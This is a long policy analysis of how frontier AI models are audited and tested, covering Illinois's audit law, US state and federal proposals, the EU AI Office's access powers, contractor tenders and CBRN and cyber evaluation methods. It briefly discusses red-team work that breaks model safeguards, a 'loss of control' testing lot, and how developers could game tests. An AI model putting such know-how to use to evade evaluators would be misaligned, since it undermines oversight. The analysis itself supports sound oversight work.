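Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act requires no licence, examination or state approval, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor qualifies. A large accounting firm that has used safety researchers on earlier projects would probably qualify. A company founded last month by five former safety researchers might not. They may know more about the subject than anyone at the accounting firm, but the Act seems to require experience of employing or contracting with experts, and their company has almost none.

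The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to a detailed set of professional rules. Audits of AI safety frameworks have no comparable rules, so early auditors will probably borrow methods from financial and cybersecurity audits. Two competent firms could disagree about whether a missed test is a material or trivial deviation, and the Act contains little guidance on this.

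Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, which rules out both an auditor that owns shares in Castell and a testing start-up in which Castell has invested. Even a very small stake appears to disqualify an auditor, because the Act sets no minimum. The developer also may not make the fee or its size depend on the audit's result.

Commercial ties are harder to classify because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". A consultancy that earns $50 million a year by installing Castell's models for clients has a strong reason to please Castell, but it may have no financial interest "in" Castell in the ordinary legal sense. An audit fee cannot count as one, since the Act expressly allows payment. If a member of the audit team owns shares in Castell, the report must disclose the conflict, which suggests that a personal holding does not automatically disqualify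 the firm. The Act also doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve or expressly stop it from selling Castell other services, so an auditor can meet the Illinois test and still depend on Castell for most of its income.

### The first reports and the penalties

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* observes that this gives the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the expertise it needs. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who began work that week would have almost no conduct under the framework duty to review, although many developers already have frameworks because of California's law. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline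 for the report, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The Act is unclear about whether officials can see the full report. One provision gives them access on request "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which would have little purpose if they could never obtain one.

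A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, while the EU's percentage limit of 3 percent would be $15 million. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. A critical audit does not automatically lead to a penalty. But a company violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework, so the Attorney General could use an auditor's finding of a deviation as evidence. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. The list of required topics limits what a company can leave out, but the company can still address those topics vaguely.

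### Disclosure in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to retain third-party auditors, until an amendment removed the requirement.

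The remaining duty is to disclose the use of third parties. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), enacted as SB 53, a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties. Its report on each new frontier model must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same words about evaluators but requires the developer's framework to go into detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 to align the state's law with California's. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

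Castell can comply with this part of both laws by truthfully reporting that nobody outside the company tested Heron. If Castell instead gives a laboratory two days with the model and reports that "independent experts evaluated Heron", the statement is true but omits the extent of the experts' involvement, which both laws require it to report. The statement could also mislead readers about how Castell manages catastrophic risk. Both laws prohibit materially misleading statements on that subject unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

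Critics doubt that disclosure is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a robust verification requirement, California may end up enforcing its law only in fairly egregious cases. This argument is strong for test results, because officials who see only a company's summary can't easily tell careful work from careless work. It is weaker for claims that an outsider took part, because the named evaluator would know if the claim was false and could contradict it, unless its contract forbids that. Disclosure also costs little and doesn't depend on a supply of qualified auditors, a difficulty that led California's drafters to propose waiting until 2030.

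The office that administers New York's RAISE Act, within the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could plausibly require Castell to name its evaluators and state how long they had access to the model. A compulsory audit would be harder to defend as a reporting requirement, especially since legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill.

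### Connecticut's benefit in court

Connecticut encourages verification but does not require it. Its scheme is part of an omnibus law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, describes a pilot of several years in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies can choose whether to apply to an IVO, and those that pass gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

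Accounts differ on what the IVOs will verify. Fathom refers to standards for risk mitigation and harm prevention. The Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026) of SB 5, an earlier bill with a parallel pilot, describes checks of compliance with state AI and data privacy laws. The difference matters for general-purpose models because a laboratory could confirm that Heron handles personal data lawfully without learning whether it can help someone grow a pathogen.

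Evidentiary support is less than immunity. If someone sues Castell over harm from Heron, Castell could present its verification as evidence that it took care, and the claimant could still try to prove otherwise. The value of this to Castell depends on the lawsuits it expects:

yearly value = chance of a claim × size of the claim × reduction in the chance of losing

If Castell faces a 2 percent chance each year of a $50 million claim, and verification would lower its chance of losing from 50 to 40 percent, the benefit is worth 0.02 × $50 million × 0.10, or $100,000 a year. If verification costs $300,000, Castell would need another reason to buy it, such as customers who insist on it. If the chance of a claim were 20 percent, the benefit would be $1 million, well above the cost. The scheme is therefore likely to appeal most to companies that expect to be in court often and are confident of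 passing.

Several other state measures address verification without requiring developers to buy it. Virginia has asked a commission to study independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Ohio's pending HB 628 concern the approval or registration of evaluators.

### The White House Accord

No US federal law requires audits of frontier AI developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to a November explanation by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

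The auditors will be in place a month before the standards for internal controls are. They could start with the companies' own safety frameworks, which would make their early work resemble an Illinois audit. A company could also meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, long before any audit takes place.

The Accord covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, but it probably can't replace the audit Illinois requires. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reporting. The Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require either.

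### Bills in Congress

The federal proposals of mid-2026 relied on private evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have IVOs assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The IVOs would be licensed mainly by CAISI, the federal model-testing centre. The FRONTIER AI Act, from July, would require IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department to assess large developers every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these IVOs would verify that a company is mitigating catastrophic risks, so a company with a weak framework could fail even if it followed the framework perfectly.

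Later proposals give the government a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so reviews would be tied to releases rather than a fixed schedule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

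None of these three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit would probably survive any of them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Castell could then face two federal assessments and one state audit every year. Illinois could spare Castell the duplication by recognising the federal regime as equivalent, but only if that regime also covered incident reporting and its audit requirements were at least as strict as the state's. The matching clause in New York's law concerns only incident reporting, not audits.

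### Middle powers and China

In most other places, companies assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but only six of these provisions are in binding law. Of the 136, ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they let the company choose.

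These figures count pieces of legal text, so they are a poor measure of how much testing takes place, and long guidance counts for more than a short statute. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. The small number of binding rules is more informative. Schwab and colleagues identify two that apply to model developers. These are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which leaves the choice of tester open, and Article 30 of Korea's 2025 framework law. However, they state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, so it is unclear whether Korea's law does.

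Where governments do call for third-party review, they have usually borrowed the idea from older kinds of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance that financial institutions should have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A binding Brazilian resolution requires audits of the impact assessments for AI in courts. Such rules create work for auditors, but the organisation requesting the audit is often one that uses a model and has little access to its inner workings. Kalkar and colleagues likewise write that businesses in general rarely have the developer information they would need to evaluate AI tools in their own setting.

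Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would impose more demanding rules, but none had passed when Schwab and colleagues completed their survey in July 2026. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and the Brazilian and Chilean bills would impose evaluation duties. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. Canada has a voluntary code, but an expert there said it carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

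China, which the survey leaves out, allows outside assessors but doesn't require them. Under its 2018 provisions on security assessments, providers of online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out an assessment themselves or commission a third party to do it. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply this duty to generative services of the same kind and require their providers to file details of the algorithm with the authorities. Technical requirements from February 2024, which providers use to prepare their filings, offer the same choice of assessor. These requirements focus on unlawful and politically sensitive content, so a developer that hires an outside assessor may still learn little about whether its model could help with a biological weapon.

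## How public authorities test models and what they pay contractors for

A government can test a model itself instead of relying on an auditor the developer chose. It needs money for staff and contractors, and access to the model, either by legal right or with the developer's consent. The European Commission now has broad rights of access but a small budget for contractors. Its British and American counterparts depend on developers' consent for access.

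### When the AI Office may test a model

*Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel of outside experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but it doesn't need the Board's approval.

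Suppose Castell, the imaginary developer, sells a small model called Wren that carries no systemic risk, and the AI Office doubts Castell's account of its training data. The AI Office must first ask for information. If the answers don't settle the matter, it can test Wren, for instance by checking whether the model reproduces books that Castell said it had not used. The AI Office can test Heron, Castell's frontier model, on the second ground without requesting information first. It doesn't have to wait for an alert or an accident, because "in particular" only introduces an example.

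The AI Office's power to test models is weakest before release. Because of the Act's research exclusion, Castell could probably refuse to give the Office access to an experimental model, though this is less clear if Castell already uses the model for real work. Most official testing in the EU will therefore probably start after the public has access, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

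Before it requests access, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other precautions, which can improve the later test. For example, if Castell explains that a separate filter blocks questions about viruses before they reach Heron, the evaluators know they need a version without the filter. The AI Office can skip the dialogue, since Castell would also learn from it that a test is coming.

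### What access the Commission can demand

The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies which parts of the model the provider must open, by what technical means and by when. Access can range from an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model, to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, for example by stopping an agent halfway through a task and changing its memory. The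 Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the text does not limit it to those levels.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission wants to know whether Heron, as Castell sells it, answers dangerous questions, an API is enough, and Castell could reasonably object to a demand for the weights. If the Commission wants to know what a thief could do with Heron after stripping out its safeguards, evaluators need the weights or some other way to retrain the model. Having the evaluators work on Castell's own computers would lower the risk that someone steals the weights from the Commission.

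Two provisions address practical problems that could ruin a test. The decision may set minimum speeds and volumes. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, gives the model 20 attempts at each, and takes half an hour per attempt. The 10,000 attempts would take about 208 days if run one at a time, but about two days with a hundred running in parallel. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise Castell could read the questions and train its next model on them. The regulation's article on access does not specify who pays for the computing time, which could matter for large tests of agents.

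The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. It has five years from the infringement to do so. A request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. This requires both a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so an alarming test result alone might not be enough. The Commission may struggle to identify an infringement if the provider has assessed the danger properly, taken adequate precautions and reported everything.

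### Experts who test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list that it draws up after such a call, or through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under test, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also take into account its own earlier appointments of the expert, presumably because an expert can come to depend on a government customer as well as a commercial one.

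The Commission should weigh these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies a contractor under the regulation. If Castell paid a laboratory eight months ago to test Heron's predecessor, the Commission should probably choose someone else to test Heron. The decision is harder if the laboratory's only recent customer was one of Castell's rivals. The laboratory has no stake in a good result for Castell, but it may hope for more work from the rival, which would gain from a bad one. If the Commission rejected everyone with a recent contract, it would lose many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because developers are their main customers.

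Castell may object to an expert and give reasons. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. That high standard makes it hard for a company to delay an evaluation by disputing the evaluator. The Commission can also dismiss an expert if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect the provider's secrets.

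### The scientific panel and its alerts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the scientific panel, which has at most 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. The members' names, CVs and declarations of interest are public.

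Panel members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term. A Heron subscription is a contract with Castell, but presumably not one that would affect a scientist's independence. A scientist who finished a consultancy for Castell in May could join the panel in June. But if the Commission wanted to appoint the same scientist to test Heron in November, it would have to take the consultancy into account, because the rules for appointing evaluators cover at least the previous year.

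The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a model. Issuing one requires a majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, test the model, demand corrective measures or close the alert. The AI Office can ask for more material before the two weeks start, so a complicated case could take longer. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if a third of the members agree, but the AI Office may refuse.

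Members receive a fee when they lead or contribute to a task at the AI Office's request, but the regulation provides none for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. This gives busy academics less reason to investigate models that the AI Office has overlooked, even though independent alerts would be most useful there.

The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November. The Commission reports that at that meeting the members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on the main systemic risks.

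### Access by consent in London and Washington

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No statute lets it demand a model from a developer, so it gets access through voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would change this arrangement.

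If Castell stopped cooperating with either institute, it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a worse relationship with the government, but no fine. The institutes may therefore hesitate to publish a harsh result if they want access to the company's next model, and the company can limit which versions they can access and for how long. Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights are public, and CAISI examined several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

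Voluntary testing also has advantages. A company may share a model weeks before release, while the results can still influence the launch, whereas the AI Office may have to wait until the model is on the market. Engineers may speak more freely to people who cannot fine their employer. A government institute can also offer something in return, such as knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that it cannot share with the public.

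The AI Office can also use this route. In July 2025, more than a year before its enforcement powers began, it joined an international testing exercise and was one of three participants that ran the tests of AI agents' hacking skills, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Europe may do best to rely on voluntary testing before release, using its legal power only on companies that refuse.

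### The AI Office's six-lot tender

The right to test Heron is of little use without good tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that in 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help worth €9,080,000. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due on 25 August 2025 (Werner 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

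The tender is divided into six lots. In the official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, five of the lots each cover a particular risk and involve similar tasks. The work for the CBRN lot might go as follows.

1. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office and agree on a scenario, such as an untrained person growing a dangerous virus with a model's help. They also set a threshold, for instance a certain rise in that person's chance of success.
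2. They build new tests for the scenario, which only the Commission may see, and fit existing public tests into the same framework.
3. They write a standard procedure for turning test results into a risk assessment, with a template for reporting it.
4. On request, they carry out more complex work, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards or "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it.
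5. They brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

Keeping the new tests private stops developers from training their models to pass them, but it also means outside scientists cannot check whether the tests are any good. If Castell disputes a poor result, the Commission may have to choose between revealing the questions and asking a court to trust that they are sound.

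The sixth lot supports the other five. It covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks and need to be tested in a realistic environment.

The winners' own announcements identify the teams for two lots and one member of a third.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors in those announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
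| 2 | Cyber offence | |
| 3 | Loss of control | |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Support for testing agents | |

According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the CBRN team includes FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that tries to break models' safeguards, SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt existing tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones where coverage is poor. It will also measure how human experts perform on the tests. These results help in interpreting a model's score, since 40 percent is well above the expert average if experts average 20 percent, but well below it if they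 average 90.

A consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the first Code of Practice leads the sociotechnical team. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), the work will include a method for modelling risks, a toolkit for checking compliance, regular monitoring reports and evaluations on request. It began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

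The notice does not price individual lots. An equal split of the €9 million would give each about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. The six organisations in the CBRN team would then have about €84,000 a year each, perhaps enough for one specialist. The real shares surely differ, since the scope varies by lot according to the notice, but the total is too small to fund six large laboratories however it is divided.

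It is also unclear how strictly the independence rules apply to these contractors. The rules cover experts whom the Commission appoints to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A contractor that only writes a virology test and hands it over has not evaluated a model, so its other customers may not matter under the regulation. If the same contractor later runs the test on Heron for the Commission, it looks much more like an appointed expert, and a recent contract with Castell should count against it. The Commission could avoid the problem by having its own staff run the tests, provided it has enough staff to do so.

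### What the British and Americans buy

UK AISI has planned to spend more on contractors than the AI Office. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (January 2025) describes a possible agreement with several suppliers worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. That is £6.5 million a year, more than twice the annual value of the EU's tender. This notice was an early invitation to suppliers and did not oblige DSIT to buy anything.

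Chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, autonomous systems, and persuasion and deception are on the British list and correspond to four of the EU's risk lots, although the British notice doesn't mention nuclear or radiological risks. The British list also includes wider societal impacts. Its subjects with no EU lot of their own are criminal misuse, tests of safeguards, work on images and sound, and the supply of survey participants.

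Individual contracts can be much smaller. *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, on the British government's procurement site Find Tender, records a contract of about £64,000 to review UK AISI's own methods. In 2024 UK AISI hired Faculty Science, a London company, to map the safeguards of selected closed models and the ways an attacker might get past them. Other spending on AI safety does not pay for testing. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records a £720,000 contract with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to produce the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research.

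AISI also wants its use of contractors to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", according to *AI Strategic Business Partner*, another of its contract notices, so it is paying partly to help an industry grow. This makes sense if companies will later need outside evaluators, as signatories of the EU's Code already do. It also means the price of a contract is a poor guide to the value of the resulting test.

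Contractors are a small part of the institute's costs. By 2025 it was telling job applicants that it had £66 million a year in funding, about ten times the yearly value of the planned agreement with suppliers. Most of the money presumably goes to its own staff and computing, which help it use sensitive information and keep expertise between contracts. The American institute started with far less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. CAISI also buys outside work, and it awarded SecureBio, a non-profit, a contract for biological evaluations before the Commission did. SecureBio therefore designs biological tests for both authorities, which spreads good methods but could also leave both with the same gaps in their testing.

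### Which risks get public money

The subjects of the EU's first four lots match the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess. The fifth lot, on sociotechnical risks, covers most of the remaining risks, including social disruption and damage to democracy. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, so the AI Office could not easily have left out such harms. Britain and the US have narrowed their focus. In February 2025, a month after the British notice listed societal impacts, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute and stressed "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

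Supporters of this focus can argue that it addresses larger and less reversible harms. A model that helped someone cause a pandemic could kill millions of people, whereas courts, regulators and better software can repair the damage from poor advice on tenancy law. Supporters can also point to a gap in the market. A bank has reason to pay for a test of whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, since it could face lawsuits, but no ordinary customer has a reason to pay for a test of whether the model can help with nerve agents. Few private laboratories could obtain the secret information that a good nerve agent test requires.

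A testing budget for frontier models doesn't need to cover everyday harms that other authorities already handle. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Act requires companies to make clear when consumers are dealing with a chatbot or an AI-generated image. Data protection, equality and consumer law also apply to products that use AI.

Critics reply that everyday harms are happening now and that researchers can count the people affected. They also object to the argument about other rules, because those rules mostly deal with one product at a time. If Heron tends to give women worse medical advice than men, the fault may appear in every health app built on it. A single test of Heron could find a fault that dozens of app makers might each miss. Everyday harms also leave evidence, so evaluators can check whether their tests predicted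 them, which is almost impossible for catastrophes.

Part of the disagreement is about quantities. The yearly value of testing for a risk is roughly

expected harm per year × share of that harm that testing prevents

If a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected harm is €100 million a year, and tests that prevented 1 percent of that harm would be worth €1 million a year. If an everyday fault costs ten million people €20 each a year, its total harm is €200 million a year, and tests that prevented 5 percent of it would be worth €10 million a year. In that case, the money is better spent on testing for the everyday fault. But if the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 500, the tests for it are worth €20 million a year, and no one can measure that chance well enough to determine which tests are worth more.

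This uncertainty is a good reason to fund some work on both kinds of risk, as the EU's tender does. The critics' case against the tender is therefore weaker than their case against the British and American institutes. Their best complaint is that a single lot covers discrimination, democracy and many other risks, while CBRN has its own lot. Whether that is unfair depends partly on the value of each lot, which is not in the notice.

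### Thirty-six people

Days before the enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. McNeil reported the same week that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission also opened a call for about 40 contract staff, whom it hopes to hire over 2027. These figures may overlap, so they should not be added together.

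The new posts are subject to budget negotiations, and the European Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). The Commission is seeking specialists in loss of control, CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, but also lawyers, paralegals and managers, so only some of the recruits will test models. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes much of the staff of British and American laboratories, and the first contract lasts one year. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that a lack of money and talent would be one of the main challenges in enforcing the Act, because technical experts leave for better-paying technology companies. He was speaking mainly of the member states, but the AI Office recruits from the same pool.

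The unit's 36 people could fully evaluate roughly 13 models a year, well below the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above the EU's threshold in mid-2025. This estimate assumes that a full evaluation covers five risks and that each risk takes three people 20 working days, the period the Code gives as an example, for a total of 300 person-days per model. It also assumes that each person works 220 days a year, which gives the unit 7,920 person-days, and that half of these go to testing and the rest to reading companies' reports, answering letters and supervising contractors.

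The tender is worth about €3 million a year. At €1,000 a day, that would buy roughly 3,000 days of work, enough for ten more evaluations a year if the contractors did nothing else, but much of their time will go to workshops, new tests and briefings. Better software could add more testing capacity, because an automated test of agents can cover many models once it is built. People would still have to judge whether the test drew out each model's full ability.

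The AI Office doesn't have to test every model, because many of those above the threshold are old or similar to one another, and the strongest come from a few companies. A dozen thorough evaluations a year could cover the most capable new releases and leave room for a few surprise checks. Those checks would give other providers a reason to report honestly, especially since the maximum fine is at least €15 million, more than the whole tender cost. But if several companies released major models in the same month, the Office would have to choose which to examine first while the public was already using all of them.

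*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. It also noted that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Sharing the work would help most with models already on the market, which any of these organisations could test. It would be harder for a model that a developer had shown to one government in confidence, since the agreement might not allow that government to share the results.

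## How models are tested for chemical, biological and cyber risks

A buyer who orders a misuse evaluation wants to know how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker do a particular kind of harm. In chemistry and biology, the buyer gets scores on expert questions and laboratory-style tasks, and occasionally the results of an experiment comparing how people perform with and without the model. In cybersecurity, the buyer gets a record of which practice systems the model broke into, how long it took and what it cost. The evaluator usually adds a judgement of what the results mean outside the test. This judgement matters most to a regulator and is the easiest part to dispute.

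### From scenario to conclusion

Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory describes scenarios in which a risk could become real, models the pathways to them, and defines risk tiers. Model evaluations then provide evidence about which tier a model belongs in.

Suppose Castell, the imaginary developer, worries that someone with no laboratory training could use its model Heron to make a known pathogen. That person would have to plan the work, obtain materials, carry out the procedures and correct mistakes. If biologists tell Castell that most beginners fail because they can't correct their mistakes, the evaluators should test Heron on troubleshooting, since a high score on textbook knowledge would be weak evidence that Heron could help them. Castell should also set a threshold before the test, for example that Heron must not double a beginner's chance of finishing. Otherwise it could choose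 a limit just above the result. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute gives related advice, which is that evaluators with limited resources should first establish which results would change the next step.

The Code's definition of CBRN risk covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they could do. These need different tests because they concern different people, and Anthropic has a threshold for each. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had already called the CB-2 judgement much less clear for the earlier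 Mythos 5 than for previous models.

Most of the evidence on CB-2 comes from people who tried to get expert-level help from the model and judged the results. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a model would give decisive help to one chemist in five, there is a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that none of three chemists would get such help, so a negative result from a panel that small is weak evidence. With ten chemists, the chance falls to 11 percent.

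### Testing with an attacker's means

Asking a model each question once, with no tools, tests it only as an attacker who makes little effort would use it. The Code therefore requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring elicitation to match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the way people will use the model.

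Matching a test to an attacker requires a description of the attacker. The Code usefully describes outsiders who might steal a model as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An evaluator could describe people who might misuse a model just as concretely. Months of fine-tuning by specialists would exaggerate the danger from a lone beginner, while a weekend of prompting would understate the danger from a well-funded laboratory.

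Repeated attempts show how much this matters. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 10 percent of tries has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and an 88 percent chance in twenty. The chance of at least one success is often the right measure for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. It can be misleading in biology, because a beginner who receives twenty different protocols, two of them correct, may be unable to tell which two. Evaluators who count a model as successful if any of five tries works are therefore assuming that the attacker can recognise a good answer.

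Buyers can compare scores from different evaluators only if the evaluators agree on test conditions such as the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. NAAIMES (2026), the network of ten government institutes and offices that test AI, issued its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July, including advice on elicitation. UK AISI has called for shared tools and norms. A score is much more useful if the report also states the test conditions.

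### Expert question sets

The cheapest biological test is a set of hard questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Office will receive under its CBRN contract, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question has several statements, and the model must pick out all the correct ones. A random guess is therefore right only one time in 16 when there are four statements, and one time in 1,024 when there are ten.

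METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Later models have widened the gap, so these questions now do little to distinguish frontier models.

Evaluators can run a question set in hours on every new version of a model. But the question writers have already framed each problem and supplied the relevant details, whereas a beginner working on a real task must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and act on the model's reply.

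### Agent tasks

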